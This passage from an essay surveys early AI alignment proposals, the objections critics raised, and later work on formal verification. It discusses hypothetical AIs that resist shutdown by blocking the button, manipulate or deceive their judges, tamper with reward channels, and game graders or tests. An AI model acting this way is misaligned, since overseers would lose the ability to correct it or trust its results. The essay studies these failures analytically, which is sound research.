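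This is a good argument against the first AI. But the updateless agent avoids a loss only because the researcher is assumed to release the virus if and only if the AI will pay. If the researcher had committed to releasing it regardless, the updateless agent would lose $150 million.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) named the general pattern in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to any credible threat itself. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. "First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other as they think, not to clock time. An agent that thinks longer makes wiser commitments, but it may also discover that another agent has already made a demand.

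Agents that commit without knowing about each other can end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different standards of fair division. The first uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Say they are dividing 100 units of energy, and the first AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 33 and the second 67, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI demands the share its own standard gives it, the demands add up to 117, and each regards the other as a bully.

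Yudkowsky replied that a sensible agent would make such demands unprofitable. If $5 out of $10 is fair and someone demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, however early the other side made it. If the two sides honestly disagree about fairness, roughly one deal in six fails, which is far better than a war. However, the rule does not determine what is fair, and a reader pointed out that the other side could use the same method to penalise Yudkowsky's standard. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn the rule into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that he could not derive one from first principles.

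Programs that read each other's code have this problem too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a program could accept only an arrangement in which it exploits its opponent 45% of the time and cooperates otherwise. It would average 2.45 and its opponent 1.1. An opponent that reads this code does better by accepting, because mutual defection would give it only 1. If both programs accept only terms like these in their own favor, they get 1 each.

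In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could avoid outside influence by not simulating others until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the scheme would prevent disaster if two sides' demands overlapped slightly. Similarly, in a game of chicken, an opponent cannot influence a blindfolded driver by throwing away their own steering wheel, but the driver cannot see when to swerve.

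Another proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each side can confirm or withdraw its own in light of the others' decisions. Its author acknowledged that this could start new races. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off. Such changes could make a failed negotiation less destructive without first settling what each side deserves.

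### Telling a threat from a bargain

One reply to the 2010 objection asked for a definition of "threat", which an AI needs if it is to ignore threats but accept fair trades. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed that "I will do X unless you do Y" is a warning if X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if X would be worse for both speaker and listener.

The virus is a threat by this test, but so is much ordinary bargaining. Suppose a seller would accept as little as £40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. If the seller refuses to go below £90 and walks away, both are worse off than if they had traded. To distinguish this from blackmail, a theory needs a baseline, such as where each side would be if the other did not exist. A buyer who gets no bicycle ends up at that baseline, while the virus leaves the AI $150 million below it.

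Whether Nelson's plan is an offer or a threat depends on the choice of baseline. It is an offer compared with never running the copy, because the copy gets a chance to finish its calculation, but a threat compared with letting the copy run undisturbed, because being switched off is then a punishment. Two AIs that want the same unclaimed resources have no obvious baseline either.

The theory would also have to explain why the other side committed. It makes sense to step aside for a boulder, because its path does not depend on whether people are expected to move. It may not make sense to step aside for someone who committed to not moving because they expected everyone to give way. To tell the two apart, an agent has to work out what the other would have done if the agent's own policy had been different. The proof-searching agents failed on this kind of question.

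Some doubt that any definition of exploitation would be shared widely enough to prevent fights. An agent's view of which demands are fair may depend on what it believed before it met the others, and a superintelligence that started from different beliefs might never converge on the same standard. Kokotajlo suggested giving an AI a trained detector for exploitation instead of an exact definition. He recognised that a cleverer opponent might find exploitative demands that the detector would miss, but he thought an AI facing such an opponent would probably be in trouble anyway.

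## How critics found the flaws

Most objections to these proposals began with someone imagining what a very capable agent would do. Others came from a calculation, a proof, a running program or the author's own second thoughts. These methods establish different things, and an author can fairly answer the resulting objections in different ways.

### Imagining the outcome that scores highest

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* puts the usual argument in semi-formal terms. A designer expects an agent maximising U to carry out plan A, which would be good for people. But the agent considers more plans than the designer did, and one of them may be a harmful plan B for which

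E[U | B] > E[U | A]

The article's example is a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its improvement at compressing its sensory data. He expected this to lead to science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. An encrypted string looks random, so the AI cannot compress it until it has the key, when it can compress the string to almost nothing. A million zeros give an improvement of nearly a million bits, and the device can then start again.

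A better-scoring B shows only that the agent would not choose A, since some third plan might score higher still and be harmless. The author can therefore reply that B is impossible or that another plan scores higher. Replying "I didn't mean that" is weaker, because it withdraws the proposal. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky values AIXI partly because its precise definition ruled out this last reply. He credits Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, with pointing out that AIXI would seize its reward channel, and everyone could agree that the specification implied this.

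### The Friendly AI Game

In March 2011, the LessWrong thread *The Friendly AI Game* turned this method into a contest. Players posted utility functions as precisely as they could, and others explained how each would go wrong in a superhuman AI. The host hoped to convince people that the problem was hard, and warned that failing to break a proposal would not prove it safe.

Of the thread's 178 comments, 21 start a new line of discussion with a proposal, if a proposal that appeared four times is counted once. None of the proposals contains an equation. About half give the AI a small goal or confine it, and roughly a third leave decisions to people or to simulations of people. The table sorts the objections into rough categories, and a proposal can count in several rows.

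| Objection | Proposals that drew it |
|---|---|
| The AI would do nothing, or nothing useful | 7 |
| It would influence or deceive whoever judges it | 6 |
| A key term has no clear definition | 6 |
| It would do something drastic to reach its goal | 5 |
| It would build another AI without the same limits | 4 |
| Someone would misuse it | 4 |
| Simulated minds would suffer | 4 |

The commonest complaint was that the AI would be useless, although the rules asked only for disasters.

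A reader called Alexandros proposed an AI that does nothing its designer wouldn't approve of. The AI would submit every plan to an emulation of the designer that it contained. Alexandros thought the emulation would reject any plan to deceive or modify the designer. One reader objected that the AI would need approval to ask for approval, so Alexandros made asking the only action approved in advance. Slepnev then suggested that the AI might come across a plan containing words that would make the emulation approve almost anything. Alexandros answered that this could happen only by accident, since the designer would not approve a deliberate search for such words. Slepnev asked whether the designer also had to approve each step of the computation that produced a plan, which would lead to an infinite regress. Alexandros was not sure how to stop the regress.

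Another reader imagined a plan made up of ten thousand small changes, each harmless alone, that together cause a catastrophe. To explain this plan to a person, the AI must pick out the consequences that matter morally, and an AI that can do this does not need supervision. Alexandros did not yet have an answer. Someone else replied that a waitress can mention the peanuts in an ice cream without knowing whether the customer is allergic. That reply works when there is little to mention, but with ten thousand changes the AI still has to decide which combinations to mention.

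Dorikka, another player, proposed an AI that would deposit $100 in a bank account and then shut down. Slepnev asked whether "shut down" covered any nanobots it had made. Another reader pointed out that if the AI could make the deposit with 99.9% probability by ordinary means, it might add another 0.099% by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who might interfere. Dorikka replied that hacking a second bank would raise the odds more surely than a war. This fairly answers the example but doesn't show that the AI would stop at the second bank.

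The most careful proposal was for an AI to make one reasonably good cheesecake, as judged by a person. The AI had about a day, had to use few resources, and could not break property law in any way that the courts would identify within a year. A critic objected that the AI would engineer a virus to make the judge like a bad cheesecake, and that the virus might later kill everyone. The proposer replied, and nobody answered, that baking takes about an hour and the AI is trying to save time. It would therefore have to make the virus, infect the judge and alter the judge's mind within that hour, for less than the cost of better ingredients.

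The critic had shown that the virus would earn some utility, but not that it would earn more than baking a good cheesecake. *Missing the weird alternative* describes the same mistake in people who propose goals, who show that a plan increases U but forget to ask whether another plan increases it more. A player made a simpler error by saying that an AI told to send bitcoins would turn its surroundings into computers. Another reader pointed out that the bitcoin system creates coins at a fixed rate, so extra computing power gains only a larger share of them, and the player conceded at once. One frequent critic admitted to writing "poetic justice" stories rather than serious arguments.

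Only one proposal received no reply. It described an AI that lists actions by how many "Descended People Years" they would add, meaning years lived by descendants of people alive today. The AI could not act, and anyone could search its list. For example, giving up fizzy drinks might add 0.2 years and a nuclear treaty a million. An obvious weakness is that the measure ignores how good those years are, so policies that fill the world with miserable people would rank highly. Two other proposals, Dai's program for generating philosophical insights and an AI that gets all its utility from having been created, received replies, but none described a disaster.

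### Putting extreme values into the formula

When a proposal includes a formula, critics can calculate what it implies in a specific case instead of imagining it. Dai considered a case in which Dr. Evil had a trillion copies, and Yudkowsky and Fallenstein asked what Armstrong's correction would do if the agent ruined its shutdown goal. Anyone can check such a calculation, so the parties seldom argue about the result.

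The players of the Friendly AI Game missed a chance to use this method. Dorikka suggested getting the AI to shut down by giving shutdown infinite utility once the AI had deposited the $100. Any plan with some chance of success then has infinite expected utility, so the AI has no reason to prefer a plan that almost certainly works to one that works once in a million tries.

Critics cannot show by arithmetic that the extreme value will ever occur. An author can reply by limiting the range of values, as Freeman did by capping everyone's utility. The reply is stronger if the limit has some purpose besides avoiding the objection.

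### Proving a theorem

A theorem covers every proposal that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has written yet. Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 result applies to Freeman's 2007 design. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* similarly applies ethicists' impossibility theorems to AI systems that pursue several independent objectives through one utility function.

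A proposal's author can fairly answer a theorem by rejecting one of its conditions. Thornley did this with his own theorems by designing agents whose preferences are incomplete. A theorem also does not show whether a particular machine meets its conditions, or how much harm follows if it does. The five-and-ten argument, for example, applies only to agents that search for long enough.

### Running the programs

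In 2013 Mennen organised a contest in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent as if it had defected. The prize was half a bitcoin.

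*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A reader then reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, defecting 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal odds | 38 | 32.03 |
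| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Mimicked opponents that passed a check; in the official run, always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with programs that always cooperate; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three separate entries | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |

The three programs that always cooperated show how much luck affected the official scores. In the repeat, Quinn's program came first and selbram's second. Quinn's program used a delay, so any opponent that simulated the program twice ran out of time and lost a point.

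Running code shows exactly what these programs did against these opponents. It also exposes errors that the author would not notice in a description. One entrant wrote a variation on PrudentBot, the program that cooperates only with opponents that would punish defection. The variation crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's command for running other code. The crash came from a programming error and is not evidence of a flaw in PrudentBot itself.

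An author can also fairly blame a program's poor result on the opponents it faced. Selbram had expected more programs that mimicked their opponents, and so more cooperation. One reader thought that people who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and neglected the simple ones. The same reader expected random programs to do badly in a second contest, because others could detect them and defect. The first contest therefore doesn't show that random choice is a good strategy, or that cooperation through proofs fails.

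### The author's second look

Dai repaired his own decision theory, Hibbard found an error in his own column, and Christiano described the danger of short programs before he published a definition that depended on a short program. When an author finds a flaw, people usually accept that its consequence is unwelcome, whereas an outside critic has to argue that it is. The author can then repair the proposal, but the repair also needs checking.

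An author's failure to find a flaw in their own proposal is weak evidence that it is sound. *AI safety mindset* quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can create a cipher they cannot break themselves. It also describes how the inventor of the encryption program PGP devised a cipher in college that he thought was brilliant, and years later found it in textbooks as a simple code-breaking exercise. *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people search mainly for plans they would like and so overlook others. But it acknowledges that this explanation may be too broad, since chess players can find moves they hope their opponents will miss.

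MIRI tried to teach researchers how to find flaws. According to Yudkowsky, new researchers had to write a simple program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if run on a computer with unlimited processing power. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would do.

### How long the objections took

The table gives the time from each proposal to the earliest known objection of the kind listed. Where the date of an objection is uncertain, the figure is an upper limit.

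| Proposal | Critic | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, trained by reward (2000) | Hay or Yudkowsky | Imagined outcome | Up to 5 years |
| Reward for signs of happiness (2001) | Yudkowsky | Imagined outcome | About 2 years |
| The same | Hibbard | Second look | 11 years |
| Compassion and respect (2007) | Dai | Rescaling the utilities | Under a year |
| The same | Mindermann and Armstrong | Theorem | 11 years |
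| Better compression (2009) | Yudkowsky | Imagined outcome | Same session |
| Updateless decision theory (2009) | Dai | Second look | 6 months |
| Utility indifference (2010) | Yudkowsky and Fallenstein | Extreme value, then proof | Up to 5 years |
| Choosing by proof (2010) | Fallenstein | Theorem | Up to 16 months |
| Designer's approval (2011) | Slepnev and others | Imagined outcome | Same thread |
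| Reduced impact (2012) | Yudkowsky | Imagined outcome | Same thread |
| Simulated reflection (2012) | Christiano | Second look | Before posting |
| Programs that read each other's code (2013) | Rival programs | Running the code | When the contest ran |

A critic who is present can imagine an outcome in minutes, while the theorems took longer. The table includes only objections that people remembered, so it can't show how long critics typically took.

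### Rules of thumb

Critics later turned their experience into general advice, mostly on Arbital around 2015 and 2016. One rule, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", comes from the discussion of Armstrong's correction for the shutdown button. The correction subtracted the value of the shutdown goal, so the agent lost nothing by ruining it.

Someone who applied the rule strictly would also reject attainable utility preservation, the impact penalty that passed all five of Turner's small tests. It subtracts any change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, whether a loss or a gain. If that ability is 10 when the agent does nothing, reducing it to 0 incurs the same penalty as raising it to 20, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it. The rule also misses flaws. The shutdown proposal with fixed weights of 75% and 25% has no minus sign, yet its agent buys lottery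 tickets and presses its own button when they lose. A more reliable test is whether the agent can gain by lowering whatever the formula subtracts.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* advises designers to expect a forbidden plan to return in the closest form that is still allowed. In its example, an AI told to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 for giving heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine, then to a new drug, then to paying humans to administer heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, so similar behaviour is likely to score highly too. Before Arbital existed, the Overcoming Bias post *Fake Utility Functions* had already argued that any simple substitute for morality would need "an infinite number of patches".

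The rule does not hold where designers can list every alternative. If they forbid a tic-tac-toe program to take the centre square, no other square is nearly equivalent to it. Repeated correction can also work in more complex settings. It worked when Ye and Benton kept retraining their grader, although their models could not tamper with the expert.

Christiano accepted the reasoning but drew a different lesson. In a comment on the Arbital page, he called the approach of maximising a goal and adding penalties for bad solutions "totally doomed", and expected sensible researchers to build something else. The article's author replied that even an AI guided by people's approval would probably maximise something at some point. They disagreed about which systems the rule covers, which depends on how each system works.

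The third rule is to look at the extreme of the permitted range. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an AI that has to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water. If more water scores higher, the AI floods the building. If any amount above four buckets scores 1, it may still build helpers to refill the cauldron, raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An AI that accepts any plan with a chance of success above 99.9% could also flood the building, because that plan meets the threshold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's general explanation is that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the goal to extreme values.

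A goal can give its highest score to a moderate value of a feature it includes. With U = −(*T* − 20)², where *T* is a room's temperature, the score is highest at exactly 20 degrees, so a critic who predicts that the AI will overheat the room has misread the formula. The critic should ask about what U omits, such as how much fuel the AI burns to be sure of the temperature. An extreme can also be what the designer wants, as when a chess program makes its win as certain as possible.

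The harder a system searches, the further it goes towards an extreme. The language model that learned to write only "Solution" for its judge had reached an extreme answer, one with almost no content. If a developer has the same judge pick the best of eight ordinary answers, the result is one of those eight, even if the judge would have given "Solution" full marks.

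## Whether informal publication explains the flaws and their return

Few of the early proposals went through peer review. Review might have stopped mistaken proposals before publication, and a reviewed literature might have kept later authors from repeating the mistakes. The history supports the second claim more than the first.

### The same mistakes in reviewed work

Peer-reviewed papers have had the same kinds of flaw as forum posts. Hibbard's repair for reward tampering appeared in a journal in 2012, although de Blanc had already described how a goal can lose its meaning when an agent's model of the world changes. The off-switch game appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2017, two years after Soares and colleagues objected to relying on an AI's uncertainty. Review may still have filtered out worse papers, since nobody knows how many referees rejected.

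Philosophy has a longer history of proposals and counterexamples. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. As Muehlhauser and Helm point out, philosophers have since answered each new definition with a new counterexample. Moral theories face counterexamples too. For example, a theory that makes promises binding might imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch must not stop to save a crash victim. Most of these philosophers worked in universities and published in reviewed journals, so the cycle does not depend on forums. It seems to arise whenever someone tries to capture a complicated human concept in a short formula.

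Forum readers also replied quickly, often in the same thread, while referees usually take months. But forum readers could only complain about undefined terms, as several did in the Friendly AI Game, whereas a referee can refuse to pass a paper until its author defines them.

### How objections got lost

Forum participants were better at raising objections than at keeping track of them. Hibbard's 2012 note corrected an error that Yudkowsky had described in a 2004 SL4 message about a different proposal. Many old links are dead, and some objections survive only in part. In October 2013, Yudkowsky told visitors to MIRI what he thought was wrong with Christiano's idea of asking what a person in a room would conclude after a hundred years. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, marks the crucial words as "[inaudible]".

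People withheld other objections on purpose. In 2013 a LessWrong writer announced a new argument against Christiano's definition of an AI's goal and reported that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The writer would not describe the argument because it depended on a topic the site's rules banned, but said that anyone who understood both that topic and Christiano's idea could work it out in about five minutes. The writer ended by asking Yudkowsky to rethink his position on secrecy, arguing that somebody might have found the argument sooner if more readers had understood the banned topic.

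Yudkowsky answered that he did not know which problem the writer meant, but that it was very probably harmless or something he had thought of years before. He added that an AI not designed to resist blackmail could fall under a distant attacker's control, no matter who had defined its goal, and that he had deliberately kept quiet about this. He asked the writer to send him the details privately.

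The replies partly support the writer's complaint. One reader said they had found what was probably the same argument earlier and had kept quiet because of the rule. Another had thought of it while reading Christiano's original post but assumed he already knew. Secrecy does not explain why this second reader said nothing, because they could have messaged Christiano privately. A third reader worked out a version of the argument but thought it too speculative to be the proposal's biggest problem. Much of the discussion took place in private messages, so later readers cannot easily check who was right.

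### What MIRI's staff thought publication was for

The visitors in October 2013 were Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky told them that people "invent FAI [Friendly AI] theories, and then don't critique them", whereas cryptographers routinely attack their own designs. He said he had discarded about ten ideas before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, which he had also come to think was bad. Karnofsky suspected that people did not take the subject seriously yet. He added that a field often has the habit of criticism even when the individuals in it do not.

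Yudkowsky's complaint is unfair to the best-known authors. Dai, Hibbard and Christiano each found serious flaws in their own work, and Steinhardt pointed out that Christiano had never presented his proposal as the solution. Karnofsky's explanation fits the casual entries in the Friendly AI Game better than it fits the work of people who had spent years on the problem.

Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who would do the research, and did not expect a future AI project to use MIRI's results to make its system safe. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he explains that this was why MIRI had publicised the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-improving agents. The obstacle might turn out to be irrelevant to real AI, but it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still thought that MIRI regarded the obstacle as a hurdle on the way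 to AI. Even an interested specialist could miss a published caveat. Yudkowsky's paper gave an example of an approach that might avoid the obstacle, but Steinhardt had only skimmed the paper.

Publication could also test Yudkowsky's own answers. He described a problem he thought he could solve, in which an AI with unlimited computing power has to learn a species' utility function from its members' brains without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains. He thought the problem might be worth publishing anyway, because his solution could be wrong. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said one reason to hold back was that someone might use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unsafe AI.

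### Surveys and reference pages

Several people tried to collect the proposals and objections in one place. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm go through moral theories and describe what a very capable machine would do with each. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. They also quote a warning that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky published in 1984, that the more freedom we give servants to choose their methods, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents", so the basic worry was in print well before SL4 existed. Because the chapter is organised around moral theories, it is less useful to someone designing an off-switch than to someone proposing a goal such as maximising pleasure.

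Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals in a 2013 technical report, which a physics journal published in 2015. They grouped the proposals into measures for society to take, external constraints on an AI, and ways of designing an AI to be safe. Arbital later gave many of the flaws their own names and articles, so an author with a new idea can look for a flaw without knowing which old proposal had it.

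However, a record helps only people who read it. The commenter who reinvented utility indifference in 2025 did so about ten years after Arbital had covered it.

### Proposals written with chatbots

Many more people can now produce a technical-looking proposal. In July 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's figures suggested an average nearer 8, up from less than 1. Even at 8 a day, moderators would receive as many submissions in three days as the Friendly AI Game had proposals. One user found that chatbots consistently suggested LessWrong when asked where to post such work. About eight months later there were fewer of these posts and more reports of machine-learning experiments that looked plausible at first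 glance. Moderators sometimes disagreed about whether the experiments were genuine.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for people who write such posts, lists a new "framework for AI alignment" among the typical products of conversations with chatbots. A chatbot infers what its user hopes to hear, so its enthusiasm is not evidence of the idea's quality. Asking it to be brutally honest does not help, because a critic that attacks everything is no more informative than one that praises everything. The essay advises people to write the simplest version of their idea themselves, in a few sentences, and show it to other people. Its claim that chatbots are unreliable at anything original is out of date in late 2026, but its point about praise does not depend on the model's ability, since a very capable model can still flatter.

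Moderators now reject most of these posts without refuting them. A mid-2025 snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* shows ten rejected posts, on subjects from evaluating AI reasoning to three-dimensional time. Moderators rejected seven for relying on a language model, two for being difficult to evaluate, and one because a model might have written it. None of these reasons identifies an error in the argument. That is understandable given the volume, but it means that neither the author nor the next person with the same idea learns what was wrong.

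*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Under rules announced in 2026, established users must put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* justifies the rules by saying that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim may discover that they are not confident of it.

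This matters particularly for alignment proposals, because critics can't tell whether a consequence is a flaw unless the author knows what the proposal was meant to do. When Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's machine, Hibbard could say which parts he stood by and which he had abandoned. Someone who let a chatbot choose the definitions may not be able to answer critics in this way.

Neel Nanda objected that the rules treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several widely read posts. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that their detector had not flagged them. They were less willing to let authors decide for themselves, because even experienced users often misjudged whether they stood behind a model's text.

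Another user argued in Raemon's thread that the site should judge quality instead of authorship, and added a chatbot's version of the same argument. Other readers found the chatbot's version empty, and the user agreed after rereading it, concluding that it is easy to forget to criticise text that looks good at first glance. One case proves little, but it shows how a chatbot can make an author reread a text less critically, and such rereading had exposed several of the flaws before 2015.

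### What a machine-checked proof can rule out

A proof checker is stricter than any referee. The author writes the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. To apply this method to a machine, engineers need a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a proof that the model meets the specification.

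ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to have AI agents produce such proofs for critical systems. David Dalrymple, who directed it until 2026, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. The model that Anthropic's researchers caught ending programs early to pass its tests would instead have needed to prove that its program gave the right output for every input.

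A checker would have caught few of the flaws in the early proposals, because few were errors of inference. The table shows whether a checker would have caught a flaw in each of four claims from that period.

| Claim | Does it follow? | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If T proved the spurious payoff, T would be inconsistent (Slepnev, first version) | No | T would only be unsound |
| With Armstrong's correction, an agent gains nothing by changing the chance of the event | Yes | The agent has no reason to keep its ability to shut down |
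| An agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box (Heinisch) | Yes | Nobody knows how to write such a function |
| This machine stops whenever it reads a 1 (Steinhardt) | Yes | The agent can keep the 1 from arriving |

Steinhardt's claim comes from the 2013 conversation. Yudkowsky had asked for an agent that would not try to prevent its shutdown. Steinhardt suggested a machine that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions and must stop at once if it reads a 1. He was sure that people who verify programs had already solved similar problems. Yudkowsky replied that an agent trying to build a tall stack of blocks would put its hand between the programmer and the button. The machine would then never read a 1, so it would satisfy the requirement. Steinhardt agreed that the agent would do this.

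The same thing can happen with much simpler programs. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a kernel will accept the proof. The specification stands in for what the user wants, just as a smile did in Hibbard's design.

Nora Ammann recognises this problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the programme's aims. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then check carefully. One of her example specifications caps the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The impact penalties used the same baseline, and it has the same weakness here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power grid controller may not raise the chance of a blackout by more than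 one percentage point over doing nothing. If doing nothing during a fault would cause a blackout 90% of the time, the controller may choose an action that causes one 60% of the time, even if another action would reduce the chance to 1%.

Proof still has an advantage over testing. In 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one if conditions stay the same, but he expected conditions to change when an AI became far more capable. He also worried about errors accumulating as an AI rewrites itself. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A proof that every rewrite preserves the goal would remove this risk, but it would preserve a bad goal just as reliably. Steinhardt doubted that engineers could rely so heavily on proof outside simple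 surroundings such as space, where little interferes with a machine.

Later assessments agree that formal verification has limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some individual cases contain too much information for a fixed formal system to certify, however fast the computer. This limit matters less to engineers who can discard a design they cannot verify and try a simpler one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that verification cannot remove every risk but can secure many of the vulnerable components around an AI, and that coding agents may make it much cheaper.

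ARIA's programme has moved in this direction. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely. The programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to developing general tools for proof, and its applications now concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the changes mainly to the speed of AI progress, but they also favour systems whose purpose is easier to state. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall, and specifying which connections a firewall should block is far easier than specifying what people value.

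Even for narrow tasks, someone has to turn a wish into a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation from plain language usually produces well-formed specifications but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof based on one "risks false assurance". In one of the studies, agents that handled transactions did not reliably complete their tasks safely even when most of their individually unsafe actions were blocked. ARIA is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. The players of the Friendly AI Game pointed these out by hand.
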